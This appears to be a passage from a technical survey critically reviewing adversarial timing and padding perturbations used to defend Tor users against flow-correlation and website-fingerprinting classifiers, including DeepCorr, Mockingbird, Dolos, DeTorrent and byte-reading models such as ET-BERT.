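Most of the published results use a μ of 0. Suppose the generator produces changes of +66, +2, −46 and +18 milliseconds (ms) to four consecutive delays, and σ is 20 ms. The mean change is 10 ms, so the function subtracts 10 from each, leaving +56, −8, −56 and +8. Their standard deviation is 40 ms, twice σ, so the function halves them to +28, −4, −28 and +4.

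### Packets cannot leave early

When μ is 0, the changes must add up to zero, so some gaps between packets must shrink unless every change is zero. The relay must hold each packet for the running total of the changes, which in the example is 28, 24, −4 and 0 ms. The third change breaks the rule that this total can never fall below zero.

The perturber can avoid this because it computes the changes in advance and so knows the lowest running total before the flow begins. Holding the first packet for 4 ms and adding 4 ms to every later hold makes all the totals non-negative and leaves the intended gaps unchanged.

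Over a long flow, however, the initial hold can be much larger than σ. If 300 changes add up to zero but are otherwise independent, the lowest point of their running total is on average about 0.6 × σ × √300 below zero. The hold is then about a fifth of a second for σ = 20 ms and half a second for σ = 50 ms, so the user might wait about ten times σ for every packet. A generator could keep the hold shorter by following each lengthened gap with a shortened one, but Nasr and colleagues do not report the running totals of their perturbations.

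Web pages arrive in bursts, with many packets less than a millisecond apart. Even if a relay holds the first packet, it cannot shorten a 1 ms gap by 28 ms without reordering the packets. It could send the two packets together, but then the changes would no longer average zero. In a burst of 100 packets that arrive almost at once, Laplace-distributed changes with a standard deviation of 50 ms would stretch the burst by about 1.8 seconds, because the relay could lengthen the gaps but barely shorten them.

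Nasr and colleagues require a perturbation's delays to be non-negative and say that BLANKET alters timing by delaying packets. But their printed formula does not enforce this requirement, and they do not explain how BLANKET carries out negative timing changes. If the experiments applied the formula as printed, some of the flows that misled the classifiers could not exist on a real network.

### Making the delays look like jitter

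An observer might notice delays that do not resemble ordinary network noise. Earlier work had found that jitter roughly follows a Laplace distribution, in which most values lie close to the centre and a few lie far out. Nasr and colleagues therefore train a second neural network, the discriminator, to distinguish the generator's changes from random samples of a Laplace distribution.

The two networks train together. At each step, the discriminator receives some of the generator's output, labelled 1, and some true Laplace noise, labelled 0, and adjusts its weights to separate them. The generator then adjusts its weights to mislead the traffic classifier. The discriminator's output serves as the regulariser, which penalises changes that look artificial. Ideally, the trained generator produces changes that still mislead the classifier but that the discriminator cannot distinguish from noise.

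The paper's evidence that the disguise works is a histogram for σ = 30 ms, in which the generated changes closely follow the Laplace curve. But a histogram doesn't show the order of the changes, which is what distinguishes an optimised perturbation from random noise with the same spread. Training a new detector on perturbed and unperturbed flows would have been a stronger test, and closer to what an observer would do.

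### What the delays did to DeepCorr

The experiments used the published DeepCorr dataset, with 7,000 flows for training and 500 for testing. Nasr and colleagues report the true positive rate in several places, at different thresholds.

| Part of the paper | False positive rate | No perturbation | σ = 10 ms | σ = 20 ms | σ = 50 ms | σ = 100 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction | not stated | 90% | | | 30% | |
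| Timing results | not stated | 95% | | | 55% | |
| Comparison with random noise | 1 in 1,000 | 88% | | 68% | | |
| Countermeasures | 1 in 10,000 | 79% | 63% | | 21% | 13% |

The three results for 50 ms look contradictory, but they could be three points on the same curve. A fall from 90% to 30% would fit a false positive rate of about 1 in 1,000, and a fall from 95% to 55% would fit a looser threshold. (One sentence elsewhere in the paper gives 95% as the unperturbed rate at 1 in 1,000, which conflicts with the 88% in the table.)

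If so, the perturbation does more damage at stricter thresholds. DeepCorr loses about two fifths of its genuine matches at the loosest threshold and nearly three quarters at a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000. At that stricter rate, the observer with 25,000 flows on each side would see genuine matches fall from 19,750 to 5,250, while false matches stayed at 62,500. The share of declared matches that are genuine would drop from 24% to 8%.

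Nasr and colleagues also write that perturbing only the entry side is enough, which would let a user and a bridge protect a connection without help from the exit relay. But a delay misleads a correlation model only if it occurs between the observer's two recording points. When the user's software delays an outgoing packet, the packet is late at both points and the timing patterns still match. The bridge's delays to incoming packets can mislead the model, because the observer on the exit side has already recorded those packets at their original times. Incoming packets make up most of a page load, so much of the benefit may remain, but a test that alters only the recorded entry flows would wrongly count delays in both directions as effective.

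### How much of the damage is ordinary jitter

Random delays also make flows harder to match, so adversarial delays are best compared with random ones of the same size. Nasr and colleagues made this comparison at 20 ms, with a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000.

| Change to the delays (mean 0, σ = 20 ms) | True positive rate | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | |
| Random Laplace noise | 78% | 10 points |
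| Optimised and disguised | 71% | 17 points |
| Optimised without the disguise | 68% | 20 points |

Ordinary jitter, which needs no generator and no knowledge of the model, therefore accounts for half of the damage from the undisguised perturbation and about three fifths of the damage from the disguised one. The test used 500 genuine pairs, so the ten-point gap between random and undisguised noise is 50 pairs, too many to put down to chance. The three-point gap between the two optimised versions is only 15 pairs, so it is less certain that the disguise makes the perturbation less effective.

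The paper gives no random baseline at 50 ms, where it reports its most striking results, so optimisation might account for more or less than half of the damage there.

An earlier experiment also suggests that unoptimised timing changes can be effective. In 2018, Nasr and colleagues tested DeepCorr on obfs4, a Tor add-on that disguises the traffic between a user and a bridge and has an optional mode that alters timing. With that mode off, the true positive rate was about 50% at a false positive rate of 5 in 10,000. With it on, the true positive rate was about 10%, even at a higher false positive rate of 1 in 1,000. The researchers had trained DeepCorr on traffic from each mode, so the altered timing was not new to it. But they used only 400 flows for training, to avoid overloading scarce bridges, and they expected a real observer with more data to do better.

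### Delays against website fingerprinting

Var-CNN, the website classifier with a separate network for inter-packet delays, was more vulnerable. The table gives the share of visits it misclassified under untargeted perturbations with a mean of 0. Without perturbations, it misclassified about 7% of visits.

| σ | Without the disguise | Disguised as jitter |
|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | 37.7% | 22.0% |
| 10 ms | 66.2% | 38.2% |
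| 20 ms | 96.0% | 89.2% |
| 30 ms | 94.0% | 90.4% |
| 50 ms | 98.7% | 97.9% |

The disguise reduces the effect considerably at 10 ms but only slightly at 20 ms and above. Differences of two or three points mean little here, because the undisguised result dips between 20 and 30 ms even though a looser cap cannot make the best available perturbation worse.

One likely reason for the larger effect is that Var-CNN reads up to 5,000 delays, compared with 300 in each row of DeepCorr's grid, and many small changes in the right directions add up. The longer input also makes the perturbation harder to carry out. By the same calculation as before, independent changes with σ = 20 ms across 5,000 gaps would require an initial hold of nearly 0.9 seconds. There is also no random baseline for Var-CNN, so these figures don't show how much of the effect plain jitter would have produced.

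The full Var-CNN also includes a network that uses packet directions, so Nasr and colleagues combined delays with dummy packets. Var-CNN misclassified 83.9% of visits with 100 dummy packets and delays of σ = 10 ms, and 80.3% with the dummy packets alone, so the delays added little.

### Padding, and transfer to another model

DeepCorr also takes packet sizes as input. To perturb them, the generator scores each packet, and the remapping function pads the highest-scoring packets first, in whole Tor cells, until it reaches a fixed budget of bytes. Nasr and colleagues tried budgets of 20, 40 and 100 kilobytes and found that padding had less effect than delay. They estimate that 300 packets carry roughly 300 kilobytes of Tor traffic, so the largest budget added about a third to the data.

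Padding was more useful when combined with delay. At a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, delay alone lowered DeepCorr's true positive rate from 95% to 78%, and delay with a small size perturbation lowered it to 59%. The paper describes this addition as 20 injected packets in the text but as a size perturbation in the graph's caption, so its exact overhead is unclear.

To test transfer, Nasr and colleagues trained AlexNet, an image classifier, on the DeepCorr data as a surrogate and applied the perturbations made against it to DeepCorr. The table gives the same transfer ratio as for dummy packets, here at a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000.

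| Perturbation | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|
| Delay, μ = 0, σ = 20 ms | 46.24% |
| Delay, μ = 20 ms, σ = 20 ms | 76.14% |
| Delay, μ = 50 ms, σ = 20 ms | 88.51% |
| Size, smallest budget | 75.32% |
| Size, middle budget | 83.11% |
| Size, largest budget | 90.24% |

Delays that average zero transfer less than half the time. The transfer ratio rises with the mean delay, but so does the total slowdown, because the delays are added to the gaps between packets and accumulate. If the gaps grow by 50 ms on average, the last of 300 packets arrives 15 seconds late, and at 20 ms it arrives 6 seconds late. The mean may be lower in practice, since μ is only an upper limit. The best timing result thus comes from slowing the connection severely, which probably requires little knowledge of any model. The size perturbations transfer well, but the ratio does not measure how many flows they originally affected.

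### Newer correlation models

DeepCorr is no longer the strongest correlation model. *DeepCoFFEA*, from 2022, trains two networks to turn entry and exit flows into short lists of numbers that are close together when the flows are related. It also divides each flow into short windows, compares them separately and takes a vote across the results, which reduces false matches. A perturbation now has to disturb enough windows to change the vote, and delays concentrated at the start of a flow would leave the later windows intact. Dummy packets can still work. DeTorrent, a defence that never delays real packets, cut DeepCoFFEA's true positive rate to about 12% at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, according to a research summary by Lantern, which makes censorship-circumvention software.

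*RECTor* (Wu, Divakaran and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that learns which windows of a flow to rely on and copes better with missing packets. The paper reports that the model withstands heavy noise, meaning unrelated flows with no partner in the data. The experiments did not add delays or dummy packets, and the paper names adversarial perturbation as a defence for future study.

RECTor's main results also use a very loose threshold. In a test with 500 flows on each side, half of them with a partner, RECTor found 85% of the genuine pairs at a false positive rate of 20%. If that rate applies to pairs, as it does for DeepCorr, the observer would get about 210 genuine matches and 50,000 false ones. When only a tenth of the flows had partners, RECTor found 70% of the genuine pairs, which would give the observer 35 genuine matches and again about 50,000 false ones. A perturber would hardly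 need to intervene at that threshold, and the results do not show how RECTor performs at the much lower false positive rates an observer would need.

*Tracing the Chain*, published in 2026, tested delays and dummy packets on a newer model, ESPRESSO. This model detects intruders who relay their traffic through a series of compromised machines, called stepping stones, so here the intruder is the one who perturbs the traffic. ESPRESSO divides time into 30 ms bins and counts the packets and bytes in each, which keeps two flows aligned even when relays split or merge their packets. On ordinary Tor traffic, it found 97.7% of genuine pairs of flows at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, compared with 76.8% for DeepCoFFEA.

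The researchers perturbed the traffic at random. They inserted dummy packets in irregular bursts, with sizes drawn from the flow, and gave each packet a fixed chance of being delayed by a time chosen uniformly between zero and a maximum. The table shows ESPRESSO's true positive rate on simulated intrusions over SSH, a common protocol for remote log-in, at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. These tests used as many dummy packets as real ones.

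| Dummies | Chance of delay | Maximum delay | Average delay | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | | 0 ms | 71.0% |
| 100% | None | | 0 ms | 49.6% |
| 100% | 25% | 1 second | 125 ms | 16.8% |
| 100% | 50% | 0.5 seconds | 125 ms | 5.4% |
| 100% | 75% | 1 second | 375 ms | 0.4% |

Doubling the number of packets removed less than a third of ESPRESSO's matches, while adding delays removed most of the rest. The two middle settings have the same average delay, but delaying more packets by less time removed more matches. An intruder might tolerate such delays in an automated task but would notice them when typing commands.

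The simulation probably understates how much the attack delays traffic. It sorts the packets by their new times, which lets later packets overtake delayed ones. An SSH connection delivers its data in order, so a real intruder's software would also have to hold back the packets behind a delayed one.

The results may also exaggerate ESPRESSO's weakness. A variant trained to compare how flows change over time found 94.6% of the unperturbed SSH pairs at the same threshold, but the study reports no perturbation test for it. The study also doesn't state whether the observer retrained the model on delayed traffic. The 1,000 test chains give about a million unrelated pairs, so a threshold of 1 in 100,000 depends on the ten or so highest-scoring ones.

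*Tracing the Chain* discusses an intruder who uses a copy of the model to optimise the delays, but does not test this attack. Perturbations made for DeepCorr might not work well against ESPRESSO, because ESPRESSO bins packets by arrival time, whereas DeepCorr uses the gaps between packets. If a relay alternately lengthens and shortens gaps by 10 ms, every gap changes, but only every second packet is late, and about a third of the late packets move into the next 30 ms bin.

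## Website fingerprinting defences built to survive a retrained classifier

Tor's code is public, so an observer can wait until Tor adopts a defence and then retrain a classifier on defended traffic. *Mockingbird* (Rahman, Imani and colleagues, 2019) calls this the advantage of going second. For example, Shan and colleagues report that Tor stopped implementing the WTF-PAD defence after the Deep Fingerprinting attack broke it.

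Mockingbird, Dolos and DeTorrent, published between 2019 and 2024, are meant to withstand an observer who retrains the classifier. Each did well in its own tests. Retests of similar defences in 2026, which gave the classifiers much more training, suggest that dummy packets alone now give little protection.

### A fixed perturbation is a pattern too

Suppose a visit to site A always takes 100 packets, a visit to site B always takes 110, and the observer knows only the packet count. A defence that adds 50 dummy packets to every visit changes the counts to 150 and 160. A classifier trained on undefended traffic may well guess wrong, because neither count appeared in its training data. A classifier retrained on defended traffic separates the sites perfectly, because their counts still differ.

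Any fixed change T that turns different flows into different results preserves the information a classifier needs. If a classifier f was accurate on clean flows, f(T⁻¹(y)) is equally accurate on defended flows y. The observer doesn't have to work out T⁻¹, since training on labelled defended traffic can produce an equivalent rule. Giving each site its own fixed pattern would be worse, because the pattern would identify the site.

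Randomness can remove evidence. If the defence adds a random number of dummies between 0 and 99, visits to A take 100 to 199 packets and visits to B take 110 to 209. Most counts could now come from either site. For two equally popular sites, no classifier can do better than

best accuracy = ½ + ¼ × Σ |P_A(y) − P_B(y)|

where P_A(y) and P_B(y) are the probabilities that each site produces the defended traffic y. Here the sum is 0.2, so the limit is 55%, for about the same average cost as the fixed 50 dummies.

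Real flows have thousands of features, and a defence has to make whole sequences overlap, not just their lengths. Randomness also makes the classifier's task harder to learn, which is easy to mistake for overlap. An observer with only a few recordings of each site might do no better than guessing. More recordings would improve accuracy, but never above 55%. A test with limited training data therefore cannot show whether a defence has removed the evidence or only increased the amount of data needed to learn it.

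Rahman and colleagues measured how retraining affects ordinary adversarial examples. They disguised visits to 83 sites using the method from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, crafting the changes against a simple convolutional network at 62% overhead. They then tested three classifiers, including CUMUL, an older one that uses hand-designed features.

| Classifier | Clean traffic | Disguised traffic, trained on clean | Disguised traffic, retrained |
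|---|---|---|---|
| Simple convolutional network | 92% | 2% | 91% |
| Deep Fingerprinting | 98% | 3% | 97% |
| CUMUL | 92% | 31% | 91% |

Retraining the classifiers restored almost all the accuracy they had lost, even though the method computed a separate perturbation for every visit. The perturbations all followed the same rule, which the classifiers could learn to account for.

Blind adversarial perturbations are also weak against a retrained classifier. Mathews, Holland and colleagues re-evaluated nine defences in *SoK* (2023) and found that a retrained classifier still identified 89.6% of visits disguised this way. Shan and colleagues give two conflicting figures for the share of visits that the method still disguises after retraining: 76%, taken from the paper by Nasr and colleagues, and 16%, which they attribute to their own experiments. The retest by Mathews and colleagues supports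 the lower figure.

*DeTorrent* gives two reasons besides retraining not to rely on adversarial examples. First, a defence has to choose its dummy packets while the traffic is flowing, whereas the observer can analyse the complete recording later. Second, the observer may not use a neural network, and a perturbation tuned to one might fail against an older method such as a support vector machine. Mockingbird and Dolos both assume that retraining defeats ordinary adversarial examples, but they address this problem differently.

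### Mockingbird and its random targets

Rahman and colleagues treat a trace as a sequence of bursts, which are runs of consecutive packets in the same direction. Dummy packets can lengthen a burst but not shorten it. To disguise a visit, Mockingbird repeats these steps up to 500 times:

1. It draws a random pool of traces from other sites and picks the one closest to the current trace as the target.
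2. It lengthens the bursts that are shorter than the target's.
3. It runs a classifier, the detector, on the padded trace. It stops if the detector chooses another site and its confidence in the true site is below 1%.
4. If the bursts have almost stopped changing and the detector still recognises the site, it draws a new pool and continues from the padded trace. Otherwise it keeps the same target and returns to step 2.

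The amount of padding in each step follows from the distance to the target. If bᵢ is the length of burst i, tᵢ the length of the target's burst, D the Euclidean distance between the two traces and α the step size, then

packets added to burst i = α × max(tᵢ − bᵢ, 0) / D

If a trace has bursts of 2, 10, 5 and 20 packets and its target has bursts of 4, 16, 2 and 20, the differences are 2, 6, −3 and 0, so D is 7. With α = 5, the step adds about 1.4 packets to the first burst and 4.3 to the second. The third burst stays the same because it is already longer than the target's.

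Mockingbird uses the detector only to determine when to stop, so the detector's gradient plays no part in this calculation. Because the targets are random, two disguises of the same visit usually end up in different places, and an observer who retrains a classifier has no single direction of change to learn. Rahman and colleagues also tried moving traces towards targets with a conventional optimiser. That version was much less robust, which suggests that the irregular path matters as well as the choice of target.

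Rahman and colleagues tested Mockingbird on Deep Fingerprinting's recordings of 95 sites. After filtering, they used 259 visits per site to train the detector and another 259 for the defended traffic. The detector was the older network by Rimmer and colleagues, while the observer used Deep Fingerprinting and Var-CNN, both retrained on defended traffic. They report no results for Mockingbird against a classifier trained only on clean traffic. The table's last column shows how often the correct site was among Deep Fingerprinting's top two predictions.

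| Traffic | Overhead | Deep Fingerprinting | Var-CNN | Correct site in top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | | 97% | 98% | |
| Mockingbird, targets from the same 95 sites | 58% | 42% | 35% | 56% |
| Mockingbird, targets from other sites | 58% | 58% | 62% | 70% |
| WTF-PAD | 64% | 86% | 90% | 92% |
| Walkie-Talkie | 72% | 40% | 44% | 97% |

Rahman and colleagues consider using targets from other sites the more conservative test, because the defender may not know which sites the observer monitors. The abstract's range of 42% to 58% for the observer's accuracy omits the 62% that Var-CNN reached in that test. A version that uses Walkie-Talkie's turn-taking reduced accuracy to between 30% and 41%, but slowed page loads.

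These results probably overstate how well the defence works. The observer trained on only about 207 defended visits to each site and saw packet directions but not timing, because the simulation could not produce realistic timestamps. *A Comprehensive Survey of Website Fingerprinting Attacks and Defenses in Tor* calls awareness of timing essential for judging how well attacks and defences would work in practice.

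An observer can also learn more from repeated visits to the same site. Rahman and colleagues simulated an observer who watches five visits and keeps only the sites that appear among the classifier's ten best guesses every time. With targets from other sites, this narrowed the list to the correct site in 36% of cases and eliminated the correct site in 20%. In the remaining cases, the observer was left with 2.6 sites on average.

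Mockingbird still depends on future traffic. It needs the complete burst sequence before the visit begins, so Tor would have to maintain a database of recent traces and distribute it to users. Stored traces are poor substitutes. When Shan and colleagues applied a perturbation computed from one visit to another visit to the same site, it protected the second visit only 18% of the time. Mockingbird takes about half a second to generate a disguise for most sites, but it needs a graphics card. Rahman and colleagues tested it only in simulation.

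### Dolos and the user's secret

Shan and colleagues designed Dolos to work without the complete trace. It computes sequences of dummy packets, called patches, in advance. Each patch is for one user visiting one site, whereas a blind perturbation serves every flow. When the user is about to load a site, their software fetches the matching patch.

To stop the observer from reproducing the patches, Dolos derives them from a secret. The secret combines the user's private key with a number that changes over time and, optionally, a value specific to the site. It selects a target from 400,000 candidate sites, after Dolos has excluded those whose traffic most resembles the real site's, and also sets the patch's exact length. Dolos then searches for a patch p that makes visits to the real site look like visits to the target:

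minimise over p: average of ‖Φ(Π(p, x, s)) − Φ(x′)‖, with p within the overhead budget

Here x is a recorded visit to the real site and x′ a visit to the target. The function Π inserts the patch into x at positions given by a schedule s, and Φ is the output of an inner layer of a website classifier. The average runs over visits and schedules, so the patch has to work wherever it is inserted. The search lets each entry of the patch vary between −1 and 1, then rounds it to an incoming or outgoing packet.

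During a visit, Dolos splits the patch into groups of ten dummy packets. At 30% overhead, it places each group at a random point within a stretch of 33 real packets. It also reverses the direction of a random 20% of the dummy packets, so that the patch differs from one visit to the next. An observer who collected 100 visits and looked for recurring sequences could defeat the defence 92% of the time without these reversals, but only 5% of the time with them.

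The tests used the 95-site dataset from Deep Fingerprinting and a 900-site dataset collected by Rimmer and colleagues. Against observers trained on clean traffic, Dolos caused misclassification of 98% of visits at 15% overhead. When the observer retrained on traffic that Dolos had defended with a different secret, Deep Fingerprinting and Var-CNN still misclassified between 94.4% and 98.4% of visits at 30% overhead. Older classifiers with hand-designed features did no better, so the protection was not limited to neural networks.

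However, an observer who trains with one secret is a weak opponent. All of that observer's recordings of a site contain variants of the same patch, so the classifier can learn to recognise the patch instead of the site, and the user's traffic contains a different patch. When Shan and colleagues trained Var-CNN on patches from many secrets, the share of misclassified visits fell to 87%. This was the most effective countermeasure they tried.

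Against an observer who guesses a single secret, Dolos weakens only if the observer's target is among the 20 sites closest to the user's. Shan and colleagues put the chance of this at 1 in 20,000. The calculation does not cover an observer who trains a classifier on many patches. Such a classifier can learn what defended visits to a site have in common, because the secret hides which patch the user has but not the process that generates patches. Unlike a nearly correct cryptographic key, this partial knowledge is useful to the observer. Shan and colleagues prove that Dolos is robust in a simplified case with two sites, but only at a sufficiently high overhead.

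Dolos needs earlier recordings of the site but not the trace of the coming visit, and a patch takes 19 seconds to compute on a graphics card. In recordings made up to 42 days later, the patches still caused more than 93% of visits to be misclassified. Like Mockingbird, Dolos was tested on recorded packet directions. Shan and colleagues did not run it on live Tor traffic and left timing for later work.

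### DeTorrent and its competing networks

DeTorrent builds retraining into its design by training two neural networks against each other. One inserts dummy packets, and the other learns to identify the underlying traffic. Whenever the second learns to ignore a padding strategy, the first has to learn another.

The generator, the network that inserts dummy packets, runs while the page loads. DeTorrent divides the first 50 seconds into 256 intervals, which are shorter at the start, when most of the traffic arrives. In each interval, the generator takes random noise, the elapsed time and the number of real packets that arrived in the previous interval, and outputs the number of incoming dummy packets to send next. It is a recurrent network, so it also retains information about earlier intervals, but it uses no information about future traffic. A separate rule adds outgoing dummy packets to keep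 roughly one outgoing packet for every five incoming ones.

An ordinary classifier would be a poor opponent for the generator. The generator would learn to push each trace just across the boundary between two sites, and the classifier could undo this with a small adjustment. DeTorrent therefore first trains an embedder E, a network that turns a trace into a list of 256 numbers so that visits to the same site lie close together. The opposing network, the discriminator D, receives the defended trace and tries to predict the embedding of the original. Its loss is

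‖D(x + G(z, x)) − E(x)‖

where x is the original trace and G(z, x) the dummy traffic that the generator produces from the noise z. The discriminator adjusts its weights to make this distance smaller, then the generator adjusts its own to make it larger.

The tests used two sets of recordings. The smaller, BigEnough, covers 95 sites, with 20 visits to each of ten pages per site. The larger, from Deep Fingerprinting, contains only home pages. In both, the observer retrained the classifiers Deep Fingerprinting and Tik-Tok, which adds packet timing to the same kind of network. The table also includes FRONT, a defence that sends a random number of dummy packets at random times, mostly near the start of a visit. All the defences had overheads between 86% and 99%.

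| Defence | Tik-Tok, smaller dataset | Deep Fingerprinting, smaller dataset | Tik-Tok, larger dataset | Deep Fingerprinting, larger dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.4% | 94.3% | 97.7% | 98.1% |
| Blind perturbation | 92.4% | 94.3% | 94.4% | 86.8% |
| WTF-PAD | 62.4% | 59.7% | 92.1% | 90.3% |
| FRONT | 42.4% | 41.2% | 85.2% | 79.7% |
| DeTorrent | 31.9% | 30.0% | 79.5% | 74.5% |

DeTorrent performed best on both datasets, but results differed more between the datasets than between DeTorrent and the next-best defence. With 1,000 recordings of a single page per site, Tik-Tok identified 79.5% of visits despite almost 90% overhead, partly because home pages vary less than a mixture of pages. The amount of training data also matters. When the observer ran the defence ten times on each training trace in the smaller dataset, with new noise each time, Tik-Tok's accuracy rose from 31.9%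 to 48.2%. This takes the observer extra computing time but no new visits.

Extra padding has diminishing returns. On the smaller dataset, accuracy fell from 52.8% at about 40% overhead to 20.8% at about 210%. Even a defence that never delays packets can slow Tor by adding to its load. *DeTorrent* cites a simulation in which two comparable padding defences increased median download times by 1.6% and 7.8%.

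Of the three designs, only DeTorrent ran on live Tor traffic. Its developers built it as a pluggable transport and visited 250 popular sites 100 times each through two private bridges in September 2022. With DeTorrent adding 88.8% overhead, a retrained Tik-Tok identified 21.5% of visits. The generator had trained on the BigEnough recordings, so it did not need fresh data for the new sites. The 21.5% is not directly comparable with the earlier results, because the observer had to distinguish more sites with fewer training visits, and the paper does not report accuracy for the same sites without the defence.

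For flow correlation, DeTorrent trains its generator against a discriminator that predicts whether an entry flow and an exit flow belong together. DeTorrent pads only the entry side, because Tor can't send dummy traffic beyond its own relays. The evaluation used DeepCoFFEA as the observer's model, with 10,000 pairs of flows for training and 10,000 for testing. The table gives DeepCoFFEA's true positive rate.

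| Defence | Overhead | At 1 false match in 10,000 | At 1 false match in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONT | 97.9% | 63% | 34% |
| Decaf | 79.6% | 54% | 30% |
| DeTorrent | 97.3% | 30% | 13% |

The DeepCoFFEA paper proposed Decaf, a defence that pads a flow with the timing of traffic from other flows. At the stricter threshold, DeTorrent leaves fewer than half as many matches as Decaf. If the observer compares all 10,000 entry flows with all 10,000 exit flows, DeTorrent would still leave about 1,300 genuine matches and 1,000 false ones. More than half of the declared matches would be correct, so those users would have little protection. Blind perturbations did worse than the other defences in this test because DeepCoFFEA could be retrained on them.

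The generator trained for website fingerprinting did almost as well against flow correlation as the one trained for that task, with a true positive rate of 32% instead of 30% at the looser threshold. The generator trained for flow correlation was less successful against website fingerprinting, where Tik-Tok still reached 45.8% accuracy.

### Retests with more training

The developers of DeTorrent and Mathews and colleagues got very different results for some of the same defences on BigEnough. Against Interspace, a defence that randomises its padding rules, Tik-Tok reached 44.9% accuracy at 96.7% overhead in the DeTorrent tests, while Mathews and colleagues reached 76.1% at 98%. Against FRONT, they reached 81.8% at 48% overhead. The results probably differ because of how the observer was trained. Mathews and colleagues generated extra defended copies of each trace and adapted their methods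 to particular defences. They concluded that papers proposing new defences should include observers who adapt in this way.

*Subverting Website Fingerprinting Defenses with Robust Traffic Representation* (Shen, Ji and colleagues, 2023) introduced a classifier that improved on Tik-Tok's accuracy against leading defences by 8.9% on average. DeTorrent's tests did not include it.

The strongest evidence comes from a 2026 study of ephemeral defences, which give every connection its own randomly generated padding rules. Lantern's *Website fingerprinting*, an index of research findings, summarises the results of retraining Laserbeak, a newer classifier, without a time limit.

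| Defence | Laserbeak's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 96.5% |
| FRONT | 95.9% |
| Interspace | 95.9% |
| Ephemeral, dummy packets only | 93.5% |
| Ephemeral, also holds back real packets | 71.8% |

With enough training, Laserbeak recovered nearly all its accuracy against every defence that only adds dummy packets. The defences' randomness had mostly made the traffic slower to learn, without making visits to different sites indistinguishable. These results do not cover Mockingbird, Dolos or DeTorrent, but all three also rely on dummy packets. FRONT, which DeTorrent beat by about ten points in DeTorrent's own tests, reduced Laserbeak's accuracy by less than one point.

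The result also weakens Dolos's argument from secrecy. The ephemeral system can generate more than 10²⁵ different defences, so an observer has almost no chance of training on the one a user has, yet Laserbeak still identified 93.5% of visits. Dolos might perform somewhat better because it optimises its patches to mislead classifiers, whereas the ephemeral rules are not tied to a particular user's secret target. However, its 87% result against an observer trained on many secrets does not establish this.

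Holding back real packets helps more, but the ephemeral defence that does this increased data by 97.5% and delay by 68.4%. Under this defence, Deep Fingerprinting identified 10.2% of visits after 30 rounds of training and 29.2% with unlimited training. Laserbeak identified 71.8%, so the defence's effectiveness still depends heavily on the choice of classifier.

A defence that resists retraining may still fail. Another 2026 study that Lantern summarises used an autoencoder, a neural network trained here to reconstruct traffic features from defended traces. Three defences that delay or reshape traffic had cut Deep Fingerprinting's accuracy from 93.2% to between 2% and 35%. The autoencoder raised accuracy above 80% against two of them and above 90% against the third.

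The same study proposes Chameleon, which randomly assigns each visit one of several candidate traces. Like Mockingbird, it disguises a visit as other traffic, but it lets different sites share candidate traces, which is meant to create real overlap between sites. When the observer trained on 20 defended versions of every trace, the best of four classifiers identified 31.1% of visits. In a separate test on Deep Fingerprinting's dataset, Chameleon increased data volume by 130.6% and loading time by 14.5%.

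Laboratory conditions favour the observer in other ways. Bhat and colleagues warned of changing pages and background downloads, but users may also have several tabs open. *Local Order Matters* (2026) cites work showing that this makes fingerprinting less accurate. According to Lantern, classifiers trained on scripted browser visits scored below 10% on traffic from real people. But the observer can improve the training data as well as the classifier. Training on traces from browsing agents built on language models raised accuracy on unfamiliar users to roughly 80%. In a harder test on continuous traffic with no marked page boundaries, FRONT lowered accuracy only from 76% to 71% for a classifier trained on human and agent traffic.

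## Padding against classifiers that read packet bytes

The padding described so far changed only the size of a packet, and the padding's contents did not matter because the classifiers did not use them. Other classifiers read the bytes of each packet, so a perturber has to choose the value and position of every added byte.

The best known of these classifiers is ET-BERT, introduced in *ET-BERT* (2022). It is a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, and it treats traffic as text. ET-BERT splits a packet's contents into two-byte units, which gives it a vocabulary of 65,536 "words" (*The Split Protocol Decides the Result*, 2026). It first trains on unlabelled traffic by guessing hidden units and the order of packets, then learns a particular task from a smaller labelled set (*Demystifying Network Foundation Models*, 2025).

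### Why encrypted bytes can still reveal a class

Well-encrypted data looks random, so a classifier should learn nothing from its bytes. ET-BERT nevertheless reached an F1 score of 97.41% on TLS 1.3 traffic, and its developers concluded that the encrypted data contains implicit patterns. Wickramasinghe, Shaghaghi and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *SoK: Decoding the Enigma of Encrypted Network Traffic Classifiers*. They point out that TLS 1.3 guarantees that encrypted data reveals only its length, so a model that learned more would have found a flaw in the cipher.

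Classifiers that read packet bytes appear to rely on bytes that are not encrypted. A TLS connection opens with a handshake that usually contains the server's name in plain text, and researchers often use that name to label their data. A model that reads roughly the first 700 bytes of a connection can therefore predict the label directly from the name.

Packet headers, which hold the information needed for delivery, offer a less obvious shortcut. TCP, the protocol that puts packets back in order, gives each connection a random starting sequence number and counts up from it, so the leading digits stay much the same throughout the connection. If packets from one connection appear in both the training and the test data, a model can recognise the connection from these digits without learning anything about the application.

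Many datasets also contain little encrypted traffic. Wickramasinghe and colleagues found that 98.9% of the sessions in ISCXVPN2016, which all three perturbation studies below use, were unencrypted. *Shortcut in Generalization* (2026) cites further work in which models relied on correlations created by how researchers built and split their datasets.

These shortcuts make the following results harder to interpret, since a perturbation may succeed only because it removes a clue that would not have helped a real observer.

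### Optimised bytes compared with random ones

In *Adversarial Network Traffic*, Sadeghzadeh and colleagues made an early attempt to optimise padding against byte-reading classifiers. For each of six traffic types, such as chat, email and video streaming, they computed a universal perturbation, which does not depend on the particular flow. The targets were small convolutional networks, to which the perturber had white-box access.

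The method computes each padding perturbation in 1,000 small steps, using gradients on batches of recorded packets. As with BLANKET, a cooperating receiver can remove what the perturber added.

The researchers compared each perturbation with random bytes of the same length. The benefit of optimisation depended heavily on position. With 10% overhead at the start of the payload (the part of a packet after its headers), optimised bytes reduced recall (the share of a class that the classifier labels correctly) to below 25% for every traffic type. Random bytes there did much less damage, according to the researchers' description, though they plotted those results without tabulating them. At the end of the payload, optimised bytes were only slightly better than random ones against a classifier that read payloads alone. The researchers attribute this to most protocols having a fixed structure at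 the start of the payload, while the end holds data that varies from packet to packet.

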